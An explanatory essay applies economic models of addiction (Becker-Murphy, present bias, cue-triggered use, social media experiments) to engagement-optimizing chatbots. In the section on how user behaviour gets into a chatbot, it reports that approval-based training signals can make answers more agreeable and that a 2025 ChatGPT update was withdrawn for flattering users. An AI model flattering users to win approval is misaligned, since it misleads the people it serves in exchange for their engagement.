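# What the economics of habit-forming products predicts about engagement-optimizing AI

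## What is a habit-forming product, and what is engagement-optimizing AI?

A habit-forming product is one whose use today raises the desire to use it later. Cigarettes are the textbook case, slot machines and social media are later examples, and chatbots may be the next. Economists have been interested in such goods since at least Alfred Marshall. *A Survey of Economic Models of Addictive Behavior* (Grossman and Chaloupka, 1998) quotes his 1920 remark that people do not quickly drop a habit they formed while a product was cheap, even after its price goes up. Economists since Marshall have tried to explain why people use some products more than they want to, and when sellers gain by encouraging it.

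AI is a new case for the economics of habit-forming products. More than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, and the company tracks how many of them return. Older economic models are directly relevant to whether competition between AI firms will make their products more or less compulsive.

### Four things that people call addiction

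The word "addiction" is confusing because people use it to mean different things. Grossman and Chaloupka, like most economists, use it as a synonym for habit, so a person can be addicted to jogging, detective novels or church. Psychiatrists reserve it for an illness, and in ordinary talk it often just means doing something a lot. Heavy use, habit formation, self-control problems and clinical disorder are different conditions, and some of them don't harm the user.

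Suppose Ruth is moving to Lisbon and spends two hours a night practising Portuguese with a chatbot. Her use is heavy, but she planned it, she would want to practise whether or not she had done so the night before, and once she speaks well enough, she stops and doesn't miss it.

Suppose instead that she chats for only ten minutes, and that each night's chat makes her look forward a little more to the next. This is habit formation without heavy use. Economists describe it with a habit stock, a running total of past use that fades over time. In the simplest version of the equation that Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, use, the stock S changes at the rate

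dS/dt = c − δS

where c is present use and δ is the speed at which the effects of past use wear off. If a tenth of Ruth's stock fades each day, ten minutes a night will hold it steady at 100 minutes, and a week without the chatbot will bring it down to about 48. None of this need hurt her. As Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), in *Digital addiction*, point out, a habit may simply reflect learning, or an investment that pays off. Ruth may be getting better at asking questions.

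A self-control problem is a gap between plan and action. Each afternoon Ruth plans to log off from a chat at 11:00, but each night she stays until 11:30. Economists usually attribute this to present bias, the extra weight people give to what is happening now. A self-control problem doesn't require a habit. After a week offline, Ruth might want the chat just as much as before and still stay half an hour too long.

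Gaming disorder is the nearest model for a clinical disorder of chatbot use. According to WHO's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the diagnosis requires impaired control over gaming, a growing priority for gaming over other interests, and continued gaming despite bad consequences. The pattern must seriously impair the person's life and would normally have lasted at least twelve months. WHO adds that only a small proportion of players have the disorder. The definition sets no minimum number of hours, so if it covered chatbots, Ruth could meet it by chatting for forty minutes a night, provided she did so at three in the morning and was losing her job as a result. Her desire to chat would not have to depend on how much she chatted last week; it might come from grief and have been strong from the first night. The overlap with self-control problems is closer, since impaired control is part of the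 diagnosis. But an economist who looks for broken plans would miss Ruth if she were in serious trouble and had never planned to cut down. Gaming disorder covers only games, and Allcott and colleagues note that the American psychiatric manual, the DSM-5, includes gambling disorder but has no entry for social media addiction.

Allcott and colleagues measured habit and self-control separately for social media use. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults, who installed an app that recorded their phone use. To test for habit, the researchers paid some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their social media use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day during the payment period. Six weeks after the payments ended, these participants were still spending 12 minutes a day less than the control group, as one would expect if three weeks of lower use had reduced their habit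 stock. To test self-control, the researchers gave some participants a tool for setting their own daily limits, without paying them to use it. 89 percent used it, which suggests problems with self-control, since a person who always keeps to their plans has no reason to want such a tool. Average use in the group fell by 22 minutes a day, and participants would pay $4.20 on average to keep the tool for three weeks. The effect would probably have been smaller if the surveys had not guided people through choosing their limits.

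The same participants answered questions about signs of addiction, such as using the phone for longer than they meant to. Eighty-four percent often or always had at least one sign that the researchers class as moderate. But about 42 percent did not want to change how much they used their phones, so at least a quarter of the sample had a sign of addiction and wanted no change. A measure based on symptoms alone would count these people as addicted.

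Compulsive use is the narrower kind that ought to worry people. It continues against a person's own considered wishes and despite harm. *The Picoeconomics of Addiction* (Ainslie, 2018) describes the core paradox of addiction in similar terms, as the addict persistently choosing what she believes she does not want. If Ruth stays on half an hour longer than she planned and sleeps well, her use is not compulsive. It is compulsive if she has twice resolved to stop and still gets only four hours' sleep, whether or not a psychiatrist would diagnose anything.

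### Reinforcement, tolerance and withdrawal

*Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking* (Chaloupka, 1990) gives economic definitions of three more terms from the study of drugs. Reinforcement means that past use raises the value of using a little more now. Tolerance means that a given amount of use is less satisfying the more a person has used before. Withdrawal is the loss of well-being, physical or otherwise, that comes with stopping.

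In an invented example, an ordinary evening was worth 10 to Ruth before she tried a chatbot, and her first evenings with it were worth 12. After a year of nightly chats, an evening with the chatbot is worth 9 and an evening without it is worth 5. The fall from 12 to 9 is tolerance. Reinforcement is the rise in what she gains by chatting on a given night, from 2 to 4. The drop to 5 when she takes a night off is withdrawal. She is worse off than before she began, but chatting is still the better choice on any single night. Her evenings will climb back towards 10 only if she stays away long enough for the stock of past use to fade.

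In Chaloupka's notation, satisfaction U depends on present use C and on the stock of past use A. Tolerance is the condition ∂U/∂A < 0, reinforcement is ∂²U/∂C∂A > 0, and withdrawal is ∂U/∂C > 0. The withdrawal condition is weak, since it holds for anything a person enjoys. Stopping becomes especially painful only when there is also reinforcement, because each unit of use then adds more satisfaction as the stock grows, and the person loses more by giving it up. Becker and Murphy likewise find that the short-run loss from quitting grows with the strength of the addiction. They add that only harmful habits involve tolerance. If the chatbot had taught Ruth to cook, her evenings with it might have gone from 12 to 15, with reinforcement but no tolerance.

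Ruth's slide from 10 to 9 is a harm that her earlier evenings caused to her later ones. If she foresaw it and gave it full weight, she made a bargain. If she underweighted it, economists call the harm an internality, by analogy with an externality, which is harm to other people. The distinction matters for policy. In the traditional model of smoking, as the economist Jonathan Gruber explains, only harm to others justifies intervention, and that harm is fairly small because smokers who die early draw less from Social Security. Gruber thinks the evidence for that model is poor. With chatbots, too, much of the harm that people fear would fall on the user, so a model without internalities would leave most of it out.

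### Why firms count visits

Engagement is measured use, such as time spent, messages sent, daily return and subscription renewal. A firm can collect these figures easily. Every message reaches its servers with a timestamp and usually an account ID, so one query can count the users who returned on a given day. Benefit is much harder to measure. To learn whether the chats helped its users, the firm would have to ask them, ask again some months later, and compare them with similar people who had not chatted.

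Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare an online platform to a party host who sees an empty bowl of potato chips and can't tell whether the guest loved the chips or hopes somebody will take the bowl away. In their model, each user has an impulsive side and a thoughtful side. If the last item appealed to the impulsive side, the user moves on to the next one. The thoughtful side decides whether to continue only when the last item didn't appeal to the impulsive side.

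Suppose that, on reflection, Ruth wants an average of ten exchanges with a chatbot each night, but feels an impulse to continue after four in every five exchanges. In the model, she continues for about four exchanges after getting what she came for. If a redesign raises the impulse to nine in ten, the overrun grows to nine exchanges, and the firm sees her average session lengthen from 14 exchanges to 19. It would see the same increase if the chatbot had instead become so useful that she wanted fifteen. If the firm keeps strengthening the impulse, Ruth, who can predict the overrun, will eventually decide that the whole session isn't worth it and delete the app, so her engagement will rise and then drop to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues assume a platform that wants only to make its users happy, so even a firm that isn't greedy can mistake longer sessions for happier users.

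OpenAI says in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cares less about time spent than about whether people leave having done what they came to do. It also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, reasoning that people come back to what is useful. Return visits are probably a better measure than time spent, but people also come back out of habit, and a count of visits doesn't show why they returned.

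### How user behaviour gets into a chatbot

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates the models in ChatGPT. The company starts with a base model that has already gone through general training and trains it further on examples of ideal answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, the company's system scores them, and the model is adjusted to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores, or reward signals, reflect several things, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, and whether users like it. Clicks on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons have been one such signal. If agreeable answers get more thumbs-up clicks, and those clicks count enough toward the score, training will make agreeable answers more common even if nobody instructs the model to be agreeable.

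Before a release, OpenAI also runs A/B tests, in which it shows two versions of a product to random groups of users and compares their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Suppose version B ends every reply with a question and version A does not. Chance alone decides which version Ruth gets, so if B's users return more often the next week, beyond what luck would explain, the questions are the reason. The test gives good evidence about return visits but hardly any about whether Ruth is glad she came back, and a test of a few weeks will miss a habit that takes months to build. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that had done well in its A/B tests, then began withdrawing it within days because it flattered users.

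An engagement-optimizing AI is an AI product whose makers use engagement measures to guide its training, design or release. Products can fit this definition to different degrees, and fitting it implies nothing about the makers' motives. ChatGPT fits it to some extent, because OpenAI says it looks at patterns of use, among other results, before a launch. It is much less clear how much weight the company gives these patterns relative to its other checks.

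### The products and how they earn money

Three types of product matter here. General assistants such as ChatGPT answer questions and help with almost any kind of work. Companion apps offer an ongoing relationship with a chatbot that acts as a friend, partner or character. Agents carry out tasks for the user, such as booking a doctor's appointment, and OpenAI notes that they can do so while the user is not in the app. The agents in OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) take on ongoing responsibilities. Minutes of use are a poor measure of engagement with an agent. A user might spend almost no time with an agent and still delegate more to it every month, so tasks delegated and subscriptions renewed would be better measures.

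The main ways of charging for AI are advertising, flat subscriptions and metered use, and OpenAI uses all three. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* announced in January 2026 that advertisements would come to the free version of ChatGPT and to Go, a plan at $8 a month. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that advertising revenue had reached a rate of $1 billion a year by the end of August. The more expensive plans, Plus at $20 a month and Pro at $200 (Fortune, 2026), carry no advertisements. Developers who build on OpenAI's models pay for the amount they use. One more message from Ruth therefore gives an advertising-funded firm another chance to show her an advertisement, and gives a metered firm another sale. A firm that charges a flat fee gets only the serving cost, which is what it spends to answer her, unless the message also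 makes her more likely to renew.

### What the prediction depends on

Four questions decide whether firms in this market have reason to make their products compulsive.

A product is habit-forming if past use raises present demand. If chatting tonight has no effect on how much Ruth wants to chat tomorrow, the seller has no habit to profit from later.

Pricing depends on whether users foresee the habit. Users who expect to get hooked will want a lower price before they start, or will stay away. If they don't expect it, a seller can charge them a low price at first and raise it once the habit has formed.

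How is the seller paid? The same nightly hour can be income under one price plan and a loss under another.

Competition matters because Ruth can keep three chatbots on one phone. A firm that doesn't try to hold her attention may earn her trust and her subscription, or it may lose her evening use to a less scrupulous competitor.

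## Can addiction be a rational choice?

Becker and Murphy argued in 1988 that even strong addictions are usually rational choices. By "rational" they mean that a person follows a consistent plan to get as much satisfaction as possible over a lifetime. The plan can be unhealthy, and someone who cares very little about next year can still be rational if they expect to care that little and plan accordingly.

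The theory became the standard economic model of addiction. In this model, users make no mistakes but can still get hooked, so a strong habit alone doesn't show that anything has gone wrong.

### How the planner decides

In the model, satisfaction at any moment depends on present use of the habit-forming product (c), the habit stock (S), and spending on everything else (y). The person chooses how much to use now and at every later date so as to maximize

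∫ e^(−σt) u(y, c, S) dt

where σ is the rate at which they discount the future. The stock grows with use and fades at rate δ, as before. Total spending has to fit within lifetime income, which may itself depend on the stock, since a drinker can lose a job.

A planner like this considers a product's full price, which Becker and Murphy define as its market price plus the money value of the future harm from using it now. If Ruth's chatbot is free, but tonight's chat will make her future evenings worse by an amount she values at 50 cents, its full price is 50 cents. If the chat instead improves her Portuguese, the full price is below zero. Heavy discounting makes both future harms and future benefits look small, so impatient people should be drawn to harmful habits and patient people to beneficial ones. Becker and Murphy give drug addicts as an example of the first group and joggers as an example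 of the second.

A person is potentially addicted, in their definition, if using more now leads them to use more later. The technical name for this is adjacent complementarity. It is a stronger condition than reinforcement. A larger stock may make another chat more enjoyable, but if each addition to the stock also does more damage than the last, the full price climbs as the habit grows, and a person with foresight may hold back. Enjoyment wins if

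(σ + 2δ)α_cs > −α_ss

Here α_cs is how much extra stock raises the value of a little more use, and −α_ss measures how quickly the damage from extra stock grows.

Suppose that for Ruth α_cs is 1 and −α_ss is 0.5, that a tenth of her stock fades each period, and that she discounts the future at 5 percent. The left side is then 0.25, less than 0.5. She enjoys chatting more after a run of good evenings, but she sees the harm building up and doesn't increase her use. If she discounts at 50 percent instead, the left side is 0.7 and she is potentially addicted. Faster fading also makes addiction more likely, because the harm doesn't last as long. Someone who ignores the future entirely is potentially addicted whenever α_cs is positive.

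### Tipping points

A rule of thumb makes the effect of a stronger habit easier to see. It is not the optimal plan from Becker and Murphy's model, since the person in it doesn't look ahead at all. Suppose that half the stock fades each period and that use in each period is

c = 1 + kS

where k is the strength of the habit. If use is steady, the stock settles at twice the level of use, so c = 1/(1 − 2k). When k is 0.2, steady use is 1.67. When k is 0.4, it is 5, so doubling the strength of the habit triples the use. When k reaches 0.5 there is no stable level. A new user's consumption goes 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and keeps rising.

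The same rule shows why addicts can seem not to care about price. Suppose a price rise lowers the 1 in the formula to 0.9. Use eventually falls by 10 percent whether k is 0.2 or 0.4. The immediate fall is 6 percent when k is 0.2 but only 2 percent when k is 0.4, because at the higher value most of the person's use comes from a stock that takes time to run down. Becker and Murphy likewise find that a permanent price change has a larger effect in the long run than in the short run. They also find that the long-run effect tends to be larger for more addictive goods.

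A strong enough habit can also produce what economists call an unstable steady state, a level of use that people move away from unless they are exactly at it. If the rule becomes c = −1 + 0.6S, with use never going below zero, a person with a stock of exactly 10 uses 5 each period and stays there. With a stock of 11, use rises each period, and with a stock of 9, it falls until the person has stopped. If a price rise lowers the −1 to −1.2, the unstable steady state moves up to a stock of 12, so the person at 11 now uses less each period until they quit.

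In Becker and Murphy's model, people can knowingly move away from such a point. Those who go up will usually settle at heavy but stable use, because the pull of the habit weakens as the stock of past use grows. The model therefore predicts that a very addictive product will have many abstainers and many heavy users, with few in between. Becker and Murphy think cigarettes and cocaine fit this pattern, and alcohol fits it less well because it isn't addictive for many drinkers.

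A bad year can push someone past a tipping point into lasting addiction. Becker and Murphy mention divorce, unemployment and the war in Vietnam, where some American soldiers became addicted to drugs. Most of them stopped after coming home, but many did not. Becker and Murphy also use this point to answer the objection that addicts in their model must be happy because they chose their addiction. They reply that people often become addicted because they are unhappy, and would be even unhappier if someone took the drug away.

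In this model, quitting "cold turkey" can be rational even for someone with no weakness of will. If Ruth expects to chat a great deal next month, tonight's chat is worth more to her because it adds to a stock that will make next month's chats more rewarding. If she expects to have quit by then, tonight's chat does little except slow her quitting. In an example that Becker and Murphy solve, the best plan at the critical stock is to use either the maximum or nothing, rather than a moderate amount. A rational addict who quits this way accepts a sharp loss now for a larger gain later, and may fail several times first while looking for a less painful method. Becker and Murphy compare smokers who say they want to quit but can't to single people who say they want to marry but can't.

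The model produces binges only with a second stock. In their example of overeating, an appetite for food builds up and fades quickly, while weight changes slowly and makes further eating less attractive. Eating rises with appetite until the person has gained enough weight to start dieting. The appetite then fades, and eating picks up again only once weight is low enough.

### The test on cigarettes

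Unlike older theories of habit, the model predicts that smokers will cut down this year if they expect cigarettes to be expensive next year, which economists can check against sales. A short-sighted smoker wouldn't do this, though they may smoke less this year because high prices last year left them with a smaller habit.

Becker, Grossman and Murphy (1994), in *An Empirical Analysis of Cigarette Addiction*, tested this on cigarette sales per person in US states from 1955 to 1985. In its simplest form, their equation is

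c(t) = a + b₁c(t−1) + b₂c(t+1) − b₃p(t)

where c is sales and p is price. A positive b₁ indicates a habit, and a positive b₂ indicates that smokers look ahead. But a local fashion for smoking would raise sales several years running and make both numbers positive even if nobody had a habit or a plan. The economists therefore used past and future prices to predict sales in the neighbouring years, and put these predictions into the equation in place of the actual sales.

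Both coefficients were positive. A permanent 10 percent rise in price cut smoking by about 4 percent in the short run and 7.5 percent in the long run. The rule of thumb gives the same ratio of long-run to short-run effects if k is about 0.23, which would indicate a fairly mild habit.

The sales figures themselves are questionable. In *A Theoretical and Empirical Study of Addiction*, Hung (2001) points out that distributors pay the tobacco tax in most states, so tax receipts show when distributors bought tax stamps, not when smokers bought cigarettes. This error may have biased results against the theory, since distributors who stock up before a tax rise would raise recorded sales just when forward-looking smokers should be cutting down. To avoid the problem, Hung used weekly scanner data from grocery stores in 20 markets across five western states.

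Long trends are a more serious worry. Becker and Murphy cite an estimate that, 11 years after the US Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking, news of the health risks had made cigarette consumption per person 34 percent lower than it would otherwise have been. They take this as evidence that smokers think about the future, and it does count against the idea that most smokers ignore the future. But if attitudes to smoking changed faster in some states than in others, a state's sales in one year would resemble its sales in earlier and later years even if smokers did not plan ahead. One remedy, which Hung applied in a rerun of the 1994 test, is to give each state its own time trend, so that only departures from the trend count as evidence.

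The most damaging result came from Auld and Grootendorst (2004). In *An empirical analysis of milk addiction*, they ran the standard test on Canadian data and found that milk, eggs and oranges also seemed to be rationally addictive. Milk even appeared to be more addictive than cigarettes. They then simulated sales of products that were not addictive and found that the test often gave false positives, especially when sales changed slowly from year to year, as is common in national figures, or when demand caused even a little of the variation in price.

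Dragone and Raggi (2021) argue in *Resolving the Milk Addiction Paradox* that the problem lies in the usual equation. The best plan satisfies it, but so do infinitely many other paths, and on all of those consumption eventually explodes. They instead estimated an equation for the one path on which consumption settles down. This equation leaves out next year's sales, and they used it to test whether next year's price affects this year's sales. On the same Canadian data, cigarettes passed the test and milk, eggs and oranges failed. A 10 percent price rise cut smoking by 2.3 percent in the short run and 5.9 percent in the long run.

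This only partly rescues the theory. The estimated effect of next year's price was twice as large for milk as for cigarettes, though in the opposite direction. Milk failed the test because its estimate was about eleven times less precise, so the contrast depends heavily on how well a short series of national totals can measure these effects.

Even conclusive evidence that smokers respond to future prices wouldn't settle whether they are as rational as the theory assumes. *Is Addiction "Rational"?* (Gruber and Koszegi, 2000) proposed an alternative model in which smokers have present bias but still respond to future prices. The price evidence makes it likely that many smokers look ahead, but it doesn't establish whether they give future consequences full weight.

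### Who needs protecting?

Because the model has no internalities, only harm to other people, such as from second-hand smoke, would justify a cigarette tax. If smokers have already fully accounted for the future harm to their own health, a tax meant to protect them from themselves makes them worse off, because it discourages them from smoking cigarettes that were worth it to them.

*Rational Addiction with Learning and Regret* (Orphanides and Zervos, 1995) still assumes that people plan rationally, but with less foresight. The product harms some people more than others, and nobody knows beforehand how badly it will affect them, so they learn by using it. Hung explains that the bad effects come irregularly, so a person who is prone to addiction can use the product for a long time before finding out, and be hooked by then.

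Suppose a companion app is worth 5 to anyone who isn't prone to addiction and does 30 worth of harm to anyone who is. Ruth thinks she has a 10 percent chance of being prone. Her expected gain is 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 30 = 1.5, so she tries it. If her estimate is right, one in ten people in her position will regret a decision that was sensible when they made it. Now suppose she learns that the risk is 30 percent for people who have recently lost a parent, as she has. Her expected gain becomes −5.5, so she doesn't try it.

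So there is a case for research and warnings even among rational people, unlike in the original model, where everyone already knows the risks. The case for a general tax is weaker, because it would also fall on people who can use the app safely. The learning model also explains better than the original why casual users and addicts coexist and why so many people experiment. In a later paper, *Myopia and Addictive Behaviour*, Orphanides and Zervos (1998) assume that heavy use makes people more short-sighted, so an addict's neglect of the future can be a result of the addiction as well as a cause.

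In *Taking Absurd Theories Seriously*, the economist Ole Røgeberg (2004) describes rational addiction theories as unfalsifiable and based on wildly inaccurate assumptions. When the statistician Gelman (2009) discussed the paper on a blog, several readers defended the theory. One replied that it makes clear predictions about prices, that smokers do respond to price rises before they happen, and that perfect planning is only a mathematical convenience.

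Røgeberg replied in the same discussion that the theory may predict some things well, but that this is not very hard when a modeller can add habit stocks and adjust them until consumption is steady, rising, cyclical or chaotic. Good predictions also don't show that the theory's explanation is right or that it can measure anyone's welfare. For example, one could probably predict a rubber ball's path by assuming that it wants to relieve an unpleasant pressure inside it, without learning anything about the ball's welfare.

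The charge that nobody can falsify the theory seems too strong, since milk failed a test of it. But Røgeberg is right about welfare, because the claim that smokers need no protection from themselves depends on how much weight they give to the future, which the price tests don't measure. Economists who work on the theory seem to share some of these doubts. *Rational addiction theory* (Melberg and Røgeberg, 2010) surveyed academics who had contributed to the theory. Most called the literature a success, but most also thought the empirical evidence was weak.

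### A fully informed chatbot user

No one has run the cigarette test on chatbots, so this is a prediction from theory. Ruth's evenings with a chatbot were at first worth 2 more than her old ones, and a year later they were worth 1 less. For simplicity, suppose the gain of 2 lasts throughout the first year and the loss of 1 applies every year after. If she doesn't discount the future and plans to chat for three years, she breaks even. If she expects to go on forever, she should start only if each year matters to her less than two-thirds as much as the year before. A companion app could therefore be a sensible choice for a ninety-year-old widower but not for his grandson, who has more years of losses ahead of him.

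If Ruth did start, the model would treat her later dependence as a drawback she had accepted when she made that choice. Her use might rise for months, and she might feel awful on nights without the chatbot, but neither would show that she had made a mistake. If the company announced that it would double its charge per message next year, she would begin to cut down now. If she decided to give up a very strong habit, she would delete the app instead of tapering off.

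A rational addict would have no use for a tool that limited her time. Real people seem to differ from her most on this point, since most of those offered such a tool in Allcott and colleagues' social media experiment used it. Chatbot users may be different, but there is no obvious reason to expect them to have more self-control than Instagram users.

Full information is also a demanding assumption. A smoker today can look up what forty years of cigarettes do to the lungs, and next year's cigarette will be much like this year's. Nobody has used a chatbot for forty years, and the company that runs it can change it overnight. Even if Ruth calculated everything correctly for the chatbot she signed up to, an update could later raise k.

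## What changes when people misjudge their future use?

The rational addict in Becker and Murphy's model gives future harm its full weight and knows how much she will use the product later. Real people may care too much about the present, expect to use the product less than they will, or both. Either mistake can leave them with a habit they would pay to be rid of.

### The pull of the present

Suppose an hour with a chatbot on Thursday night would give Ruth 10 units of enjoyment but make her tired at work on Friday, a loss of 12 units. On Monday she sees that the hour would leave her 2 units worse off, so she plans to go to bed. On Thursday night the enjoyment is immediate and the tiredness is still to come. If she gives everything after that night only 70 percent of its proper weight, the loss shrinks to 8.4, the hour seems worth 1.6, and she stays up.

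Economists write this as

U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

where u₀ is satisfaction now and u₁, u₂ and so on are satisfaction in later periods. The factor δ measures ordinary patience and β measures present bias. When β is 1, the formula describes a rational planner. When β is below 1, everything after the present moment loses the same extra share of its value. In Ruth's case β is 0.7 and, for simplicity, δ is 1. On Monday both the enjoyment and the tiredness lie in the future, so she shrinks both by the same share and her plan comes out right. According to O’Donoghue and Rabin (2002), in *Addiction and Present-Biased Preferences*, economists first used the formula in 1968 to describe how much one generation cares about the next, and David Laibson applied it to self-control in the 1990s.

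Impatience alone would not make Ruth break her plan. If she had no present bias but cared 30 percent less about each day than about the day before, she would choose the hour on Monday and make the same choice on Thursday. She would still be tired on Friday, but she would have followed her plan.

The internality is the part of the cost that Ruth ignores on Thursday night, which is 30 percent of 12, or 3.6. If she had to pay 3.6 on the spot, the hour would seem worth 10 − 3.6 − 8.4 = −2, as it did on Monday. A charge of 2 would also have sent her to bed, but it would be too low on other nights. With a charge of 3.6, she makes the right choice whatever the hour is worth. If a friend had just left her and the hour was worth 13, she would pay the charge and stay up, as she would have planned to.

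Gruber and Koszegi conclude from psychological experiments that people discount small rewards by roughly 10 to 30 percent over a week, which implies a β of at least 0.7. Ruth's bias is therefore strong but not unrealistic.

### Smokers who look ahead

Gruber and Koszegi added present bias to Becker and Murphy's model and asked whether evidence on smoking could distinguish the two versions. They first looked for a better test of whether smokers look ahead at all. Earlier tests assumed that smokers know next year's price, but states enacted only 8 of the 160 increases in state cigarette taxes between 1973 and 1996 more than a year before the increase took effect. When Gruber and Koszegi reran the 1994 test with taxes and gave each state its own time trend, the main result changed sign.

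They therefore studied the months after a tax increase passed but before it took effect, when smokers could know about the higher price but didn't yet have to pay it. Sales figures were misleading because smokers stockpiled cigarettes. In November 1988, Californians learned that the state's tax would rise from 10 to 35 cents a pack in January. Monthly sales jumped from 6.7 packs per person in November to 8.7 in December, then dropped to around 6.

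To measure smoking rather than cigarette purchases, the economists used birth records, which since 1989 had noted how much the mother smoked. The records provided about 4 million observations a year. When a state passed a tax that would raise the price of cigarettes by 10 percent, mothers had already cut their smoking by about 1.8 percent before the price changed. When the economists allowed for a separate trend in each state, the estimate was 1.5 percent.

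This is better evidence than the annual sales figures, since slow changes in attitudes can't easily explain a drop in those months. But women who have just given birth aren't typical smokers, and news of a tax might make them less willing to admit to smoking. Gruber and Koszegi searched Boston newspapers from around the time of two Massachusetts tax increases and found no new anti-smoking advertising, which is only slightly reassuring.

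The result rules out the possibility that smokers ignore the future entirely, but it doesn't show that they have self-control. A smoker with a β of 0.7 still gives next month 70 percent of its proper weight. If she expects a higher price to make her smoke less next month, she, like a rational smoker, has a reason to weaken her habit now so that cutting down will be easier. In principle, one could estimate β by comparing how smokers respond to taxes one and two months away, but the data were too imprecise.

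Gruber and Koszegi drew their evidence on self-control from what smokers say and do about quitting. In one study, smokers tore up a dollar bill for every cigarette above their daily limit. A rational smoker might pay for something that makes it easier not to smoke, but would have no reason to make smoking more unpleasant. More than half of serious attempts to quit fail within a week. That could be rational experimentation, as Becker and Murphy argued, but smokers seem unlikely to need so many experiments to learn that quitting is hard.

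Young smokers' forecasts are stronger evidence that people misjudge their future use. Only 31 percent of final-year high school smokers who said they would stop within five years had done so. Among those who smoked more than a pack a day, expectations barely predicted behavior. Five years later, 74 percent of those who had expected to stop were still smoking, compared with 72 percent of those who had expected to continue.

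Gruber and Koszegi estimate that a pack of cigarettes costs the smoker about $30 in lost years of life, roughly 100 times the usual estimates of its cost to other people. If smokers ignore even a tenth of this, the ignored cost, or internality, is about $3 a pack.

### Is it better to know your own weakness?

O'Donoghue and Rabin show that sophisticated users, who foresee their future lapses of self-control, don't always do better than naive users, who don't foresee them. In their model, a person chooses in each period whether to use the product, and past use leaves them worse off in the present, especially if they abstain.

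Suppose an evening with a companion app is worth 2.5 to Ruth. Having used it the night before lowers her well-being tonight by 4 if she chats again and by 10 if she stays away. The habit ends after one night away. If she chats every night, she is 1.5 worse off each night than if she had never started. Quitting makes her worse off by 10, but only once, so with years ahead of her she should quit at once.

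Suppose Ruth is hooked and naive, with a β of 0.7. Quitting tonight would cost her 10. Chatting tonight and quitting tomorrow would cost 1.5 now and 10 tomorrow, which she discounts to 7, for a total of 8.5. So she decides to quit tomorrow. The next night she makes the same calculation and puts it off again. After a week the delay has cost her 10.5, more than quitting would have, and she still expects to quit the next day.

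If she is sophisticated, she knows she will be tempted to delay again tomorrow. Delaying two nights feels like a loss of 9.55, which she can accept. Delaying three nights feels like a loss of 10.6, which is worse than quitting now, so she puts off quitting for two nights at most.

Now suppose an evening's chat is worth 3 instead of 2.5, and Ruth has not started. If she is naive, she believes she will stay away tomorrow, so she expects tonight's chat to do the full 10 in harm. That feels like 7, which is more than 3, so she doesn't start. If she is sophisticated, she may expect to give in tomorrow whatever she does tonight. Because she expects to give in, she counts only 4 in harm from tonight's chat. That feels like 2.8, which is less than 3, so she chats, and tomorrow she reasons the same way.

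O'Donoghue and Rabin doubt that this kind of fatalism explains much real addiction, because temptation usually weakens with age, and someone who expects to grow out of a product has no reason to see addiction as inevitable. Naive users are in more danger. If Ruth's mother dies and the chat is worth 8 for one evening, naive Ruth will start, since 8 is more than 7. The next day it is worth 2.5 again, but she is now hooked and plans to quit tomorrow. O'Donoghue and Rabin conclude that, in realistic conditions, self-control problems plausibly cause severely harmful addiction only when people are at least partly unaware of those problems.

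Their conclusion is theoretical and assumes that people can't use outside help to commit to future behavior. If they can, sophisticated users should do better still, since naive users see no need for such help. But Gruber and Koszegi doubt that the market would supply it for long. If one firm sold an injection that made smoking painful, another could profit by selling a drug that took the pain away.

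### Use that begins with a cue

So far, Ruth's mistakes have been miscalculations. In *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes*, Bernheim and Rangel (2004) propose that addicts often don't calculate at all. They assume that addicts often use by mistake, that experience makes addicts sensitive to cues that trigger the mistake, and that addicts know this and try to manage it.

*Bernheim and Rangel (2004) on Cues and Addiction* (2015), an outline of the 2004 paper, explains that a cue can put a person into a "hot" mode, in which they take the drug regardless of their preferences. The more they have used the drug, the more sensitive they are to the cue. They can want the drug intensely without liking it much.

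Suppose a companion app sends Ruth a notification at 11:00 every night. After a month of use, it triggers the hot mode one night in ten, and after a year, one night in two. A charge of 3.6 would correct her present bias but do little in the hot mode, because she isn't comparing costs then. It would help much more if she switched off notifications in the afternoon, before the nightly one arrived. An experiment could distinguish present bias from cue-triggered use by testing whether users respond more to a small price or to the removal of a cue.

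Bernheim and Rangel developed their account for addictive substances, which they argue interfere with how the brain forecasts pleasure. Whether a chatbot's messages do anything similar is an open question.

### Paying people to scroll less

Social media is closer to chatbots than cigarettes are, and Allcott and colleagues could assign prices and limits at random instead of waiting for a legislature to change the law. They ran the experiment from March to July 2020 and recruited participants through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. The main analysis included 1,933 people. The researchers tracked use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which people find especially tempting. Participants spent an average of 153 minutes a day on them. A random quarter of the participants received the payments, and a separate random draw gave 60 percent of all participants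 access to the limits.

The payments cut use by 39 percent, or 56 minutes a day. The reduction shrank to 19 minutes a day in the three weeks after the payments ended and 12 in the three weeks after that. If people will give up more than a third of their use for $2.50 an hour, that part of it can't be worth much to them.

The researchers announced the payments three weeks before they began, which makes this a cleaner version of the cigarette test. Someone who plans ahead should cut down during the wait. Use fell by about 5 minutes a day, but mostly in the first half of the wait, when a planner would have had less reason to cut down. In the second half it fell by only 2 minutes a day, while the researchers' model predicts a fall of 16 minutes for people who take full account of their habits.

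Yet when asked, the same people correctly predicted that their use would stay lower after the payments ended. They seem to have understood that social media is habit-forming but ignored this when deciding whether to open Instagram. Economists call this projection bias, which means choosing as if your future tastes will match your present ones. If chatbot users are similar, telling them that a product is habit-forming may not change how much they use it.

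Changes to the optional daily limits took effect only the next day, so participants had to decide in advance. When they reached a limit, some could override it immediately, some had to wait 2, 5 or 20 minutes, and some couldn't override it at all. The limits cut use by an average of 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent, and 78 percent of the group still had limits tight enough to matter in the last three weeks. About half of the time saved went to other apps on the phone. The payments caused no such shift, and the researchers don't know why.

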